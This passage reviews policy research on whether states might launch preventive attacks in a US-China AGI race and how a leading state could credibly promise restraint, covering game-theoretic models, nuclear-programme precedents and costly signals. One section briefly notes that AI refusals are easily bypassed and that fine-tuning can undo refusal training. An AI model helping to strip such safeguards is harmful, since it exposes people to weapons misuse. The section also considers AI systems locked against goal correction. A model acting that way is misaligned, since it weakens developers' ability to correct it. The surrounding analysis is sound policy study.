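Beliefs about AGI can also make an attack less likely. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy the results and try to put them to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American projects and would have little reason to destroy them.

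Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise about a Chinese crash programme, gives some evidence of how expectations affect advice. RAND ran it six times. Participants discussed the crisis under a simulated national security adviser and recommended a response to the president. In the scenario, the Chinese programme had a $200 billion budget and a 12-month deadline, and an American company that claimed to have reached AGI asked for government support. Girven, who works on the project, says each session in the wider series lasts two hours and his team has run 52 across nine scenarios.

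Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. The exercise could not show that these beliefs caused the advice, since hawkish people may be more inclined to expect a first-mover advantage. An aggressive response also need not mean an attack, and many of the participants' proposals concerned investment, energy rules and access to data.

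The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Governments cannot track AI progress the way they count missiles, because much of it is in private code and data. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster transition could therefore be safer, if governments could follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and computing power use. AGI might then help leaders predict how their rivals would react in a crisis.

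Kreps mostly describes a problem of private information, and solving it would not solve the commitment problem. If the coming shift in power is small, better information would reassure everyone. But if it is large, the declining state would become certain that it was about to be much weaker, which would give it a stronger reason to attack. More openness is therefore safest if Fearon is right about what AGI can do.

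RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that leaders may also avoid great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is. The ambiguous period could be shorter than Kreps expected. In 2025 she assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect it within a decade.

### Whether a strike would pay

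Leaders who do expect a large shift still have to decide whether attacking would help. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give the most direct analysis of that decision. The newsletter Import AI quotes their four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the different kinds of preventive action would be
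- how much they would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

Fearon's condition includes the size of the shift and the cost of war, but not the effectiveness of a strike, because his model assumes that the winner of a war keeps everything permanently. Whether conflict is inevitable bears on how likely the rival's rise is to end in the state's elimination.

Burdette and Demelash used three scenarios to study how pressure for preventive action might lead to war, and judged that war was unlikely. They found that a state was more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the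 change to be rapid and the first-mover advantage to last.

Fearon's model suggests why the state with AGI would be the more likely attacker. When a rival is about to catch up, the state with the monopoly becomes the declining state, but it is still strong. If it would win a war nine times in ten, fighting is worth 9 minus the cost of war, while the worst possible peace is worth 1. It might therefore accept any cost below 8 to prevent a large enough shift. A state that would win only three times in ten would accept no cost above 2. The monopolist would also know from experience what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to rely on a forecast. But Fearon would reject the nine-in-ten figure for a war against a nuclear power, so this reasoning applies better to rivals without nuclear weapons.

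Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless, but they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Mueller thinks smaller attacks are harder to deter, since the attacker may expect to lose little and may hope to stay hidden. But an attack small enough to hide may have little effect.

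### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to do either when the two had fought before, when their foreign-policy interests diverged and when the state with the programme was highly autocratic. That would make the United States more likely to consider attacking China than the reverse. But a state can consider an attack and not launch one, as when American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it.

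Leventoğlu and Slantchev's work points to the difficulty that a strike's results can be temporary, as the recent attacks on Iran illustrate. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the Pentagon estimated that they had set the programme back by up to two years. The two countries were bombing Iran again in 2026, although that war had wider aims.

Like nuclear sites, data centres are large, expensive and hard to move, and Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that a state can hit them from a distance. An attack on either kind of site would probably delay the work rather than end it, and might drive it into better-protected sites.

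The comparison with Iran is weakest on retaliation. Israel and the United States did not have to fear a nuclear response because Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States would have to fear one from each other. AI is also easier to rebuild than a nuclear program, because a trained model is a set of files, and copies can survive the destruction of the building where engineers made it.

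Targets would also be harder to choose. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but the same computer chips can serve hospitals, banks and weapons designers. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, notes that outsiders struggle to verify how a country is using its computing power, and that one country may operate a data centre in another. An attack on a rival's AI could therefore hit a third country.

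None of this would protect data centres once a war had started for other reasons. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either power might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. The escalation that makes a peacetime strike risky would already have begun.

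## Whether the leading state could make a believable promise of restraint

A leading state could try to avoid a preventive attack by convincing its rivals that they would be safe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. They define restraint as a policy of not threatening rivals' survival even if the leading state becomes able to. Under this policy, the United States could still build AGI and profit from it. They think a decisive strategic advantage may be impossible, but a rival might still attack if it fears one.

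One argument for restraint is that it serves American self-interest, since a war with a rival of similar strength would be terrible even if the United States won. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. Private companies lead AI development, but the promise of restraint would have to come from the government because rivals may not separate the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

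### Why the promise is hard to believe

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles, the first of which they call the power shift problem. A promise usually binds a state because breaking it would bring a heavy penalty, but a penalty that would deter the United States today might be trivial once the country was dominant and AGI had transformed its economy.

The other is the type shift problem. A state's aims can change, though most models of signalling assume they don't. Governments change, and leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a record of past restraint proves little. In the model, a rival that fully trusts the current government will still attack if the chance of such a change, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if the leading state turned on it, is greater than what it would lose by attacking. If it would lose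 a third as much by attacking, a 40% chance is enough.

### Four costly signals

Anyone can promise restraint, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals, which are actions that make a promise more believable because they require a sacrifice from whoever makes it. They take four kinds of signal from the political scientist Kai Quek.

A state ties its hands by arranging to be worse off later if it breaks its word. For example, a president could stake the country's reputation on a public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty. But American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Other governments can punish a state only while it still needs them. Patell and Guest think the United States would still have some reason to keep its word, because it might prefer being rich and admired to ruling as a tyrant, but this probably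 wouldn't be enough to make the promise believable.

Sunk costs are costs that a state pays now whatever it does later, such as the expense of mobilising troops in a crisis. Installment costs also don't depend on what the state does, but the state pays them in the future. If a state builds a military base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost.

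Reducible costs are paid in advance, but the state can recover some of the money by doing what it said it would. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but reduce a country's losses if it carries out a threat to fight. A state signalling restraint would instead need a cost it could recover by keeping the peace, such as a refundable deposit.

Patell and Guest compare the four in a simple game. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival doesn't. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating the rival. Suppose an aggressive leader gains 20 from it, a preventive attack would cost either kind of leader 7, and the signal costs 25. The table shows an aggressive leader's payoffs if the signal persuades its rival not to attack.

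| Signal | When the leader pays | If it dominates | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later, if it breaks its promise | 20 − 25 = −5 | 0 |
| Sunk costs | now, whatever it does later | 20 − 25 = −5 | −25 |
| Installment costs | later, whatever it does | 20 − 25 = −5 | −25 |
| Reducible costs | now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | 20 − 25 = −5 | 0 |

With sunk or installment costs, an aggressive leader still gains 20 by dominating, just as it would without any signal. A leader's willingness to bear these costs also reveals nothing about its aims, because an aggressive leader can match any cost that a restrained one would accept. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 7 to avoid an attack, while an aggressive one would accept up to 27 because it would also get the chance to dominate.

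Tying hands and reducible costs can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 20. The rival still can't tell which kind of leader it faces, but it doesn't need to, because both kinds would hold back. Making the penalty that large is difficult because reputation is probably worth too little, and no government may be willing to put up a deposit as large as the value of dominance.

An aggressive leading state would reveal itself in one case, by refusing to make a binding promise. It may refuse if it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects its rival to develop AGI too.

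### Giving up the ability to dominate

The leader could also try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or systems that can but refuse to, even when the government orders them to. Dangerous abilities may emerge as AI becomes more generally capable, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Refusals are unreliable too, and users have found many ways around them.

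A rival would have to check that the AI systems it knew about had these limits, and that no secret systems existed. Anyone with a model's files can easily undo its training to refuse, so one inspection would not be enough. Ruling out secret systems might mean monitoring much of the computing power in the United States. American developers would resist close inspection, since it could teach the rival how to build better AI.

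Even an AI system that refused all military work could help its owner dominate. It might discover a new material or manufacturing method that human engineers then used in weapons. To prevent this, the leading state would have to keep its AI out of much useful research.

AI systems also help to build their successors, so the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. A system might refuse to help create any successor without the same limits. But developers want to be able to correct a system's goals if something goes wrong, and this arrangement would deliberately make that harder. It could also make a badly chosen or malicious rule permanent.

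### What the United States could do soon

Patell and Guest think several measures together might be enough, but they don't expect any single one to be. Diplomacy is the easiest to start. A private assurance is easy to give and proves little, but regular meetings give a rival new evidence about the leader's aims as governments change. They also help the leader find out whether the rival believes its assurances.

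The 2026 talks between the United States and China show the limits of verbal assurance. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

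A rule about human involvement may prevent some accidents, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a president could still order an attack on a weaker rival. Vague terms also do little to constrain either state, because violations are hard to prove. AsiaOne reported that in the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said American labs needed to keep their technological lead. Neither step broke the agreement, but Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, expects rivals to give more weight to a state's actions than to its words when they conflict.

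The United States could also change the AI systems themselves. Developers often publish a model specification, which describes how they want their AI to behave, and they could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to it. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Adding the promise to a specification would be a weak signal, because developers can rewrite the document and models don't always follow it. Limits on what AI can do would be harder to evade if they were built into chips, but the technology may need several more years of work.

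Other measures concern who could order or stop an attack. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the government could require an audit whenever someone removes the limits on an AI system. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI, and a larger say in decisions to use force. Presidents have launched limited strikes without congressional approval, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018.

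New laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week. An AI-directed first strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. The president can also limit what most members of Congress learn about covert operations, sometimes indefinitely. Closing these gaps would make a promise more believable, but Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons might also convince a rival that such weapons were coming soon.

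### More speculative mechanisms

As a deposit on its promise, the United States could place many of its AI chips in escrow in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so the United States couldn't wait to get them back and then attack. But a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take the chips by force, unless the host destroyed them first.

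Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To make a promise of restraint believable, they would have to make up a large part of the leading state's arsenal, and the rival would need to know that nobody had tampered with them. Their owner might try to set them off by faking an attack, while an enemy might try to hide a real one. A simpler limit would be easier to trust. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, which requires it to detect only its own location.

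A third mechanism would punish a first strike automatically, perhaps by cutting the power to important military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A penalty that could disable a country's defences would be much more dangerous, because an enemy might trigger it with false evidence. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today, and they aren't sure it should.

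### How much reassurance is enough

These measures look inadequate if a rival is certain that the leader will destroy it. But to expect that, the rival must believe that dominance is possible, that the leader is on track to achieve it, and that the leader would use it to destroy the rival. Patell and Guest think real governments would have doubts about all three, so modest reassurance might be enough.

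For example, in the fourth case in the first section, the declining state would lose 7 in a war and 20 if it were eliminated. It attacks only if it thinks the probability of elimination is above 7/18, or about 0.39.

Suppose the rival thinks there is an 80% chance that dominance is possible, an 80% chance that the leader will achieve it if so, and an 80% chance that the leader would then destroy the rival. The rival therefore sees about a 51% chance of being destroyed (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and it attacks. If the leader's promises lower the last figure to 60% and leave the others unchanged, the chance falls to about 38% and the rival holds back, even though it still thinks a dominant leader would probably destroy it.

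If the rival were certain that the leader would become dominant, the leader would have to bring the last figure below 39%. But if the rival put only a 60% chance on each of the first two steps, it would hold back even if it expected no mercy, because the combined probability would be 36% (0.6 × 0.6), which is already below that threshold.

This also means a promise can stop working as AI improves. If new evidence raises the first two figures to 90%, a 60% chance of hostile intentions gives 0.49, and the rival attacks after all. The leader would have to offer more reassurance as it became more powerful, and it could only guess at its rival's estimates. Sabotage that would do the rival itself little harm is harder to prevent than war, because a rival that expects it to work would find it worthwhile at a much lower level of fear.

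Time may help, however. A rival that expects to catch up needs to trust the leader only until then.

### Relying on more than a promise

Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, treats reassurance as one of three strategies for preventing attacks on AI projects. A state can protect its projects by hiding, hardening or dispersing them, and might strike first at its rival's means of attack, though that could start the war it wants to avoid. It can threaten to retaliate, but this works poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Or it can reassure its rival, for example by being open about its AI work or sharing some of the benefits.

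These strategies can conflict. A state that leaves its data centres exposed to show that it has no plan to dominate cannot also protect them fully. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicions while making the rival stronger. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. He considers reassurance between the United States and China an ambitious goal for now, and sees more promise in measures that protect a state without threatening anyone, such as backup facilities and better ways to trace attacks.

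Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the threat of such attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he also wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. A promise not to attack has its own commitment problem, because a state that comes to fear for its survival has the strongest reason to break it.

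Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. His plan also includes better intelligence about rival projects, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind and, most importantly, a society and AI industry that can withstand attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no state suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. If he is right, Fearon's model implies that rivals would have little reason to attack. If a breakthrough came suddenly, preventing an attack would depend much more on the promises.

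*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an approach that depends less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course progress towards AGI takes. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. A country that is confident it could survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack to prevent it. But American preparations would do little to reassure China about an American lead, because China would need confidence in its own defences. They could also alarm China if they seemed to weaken its nuclear deterrent.
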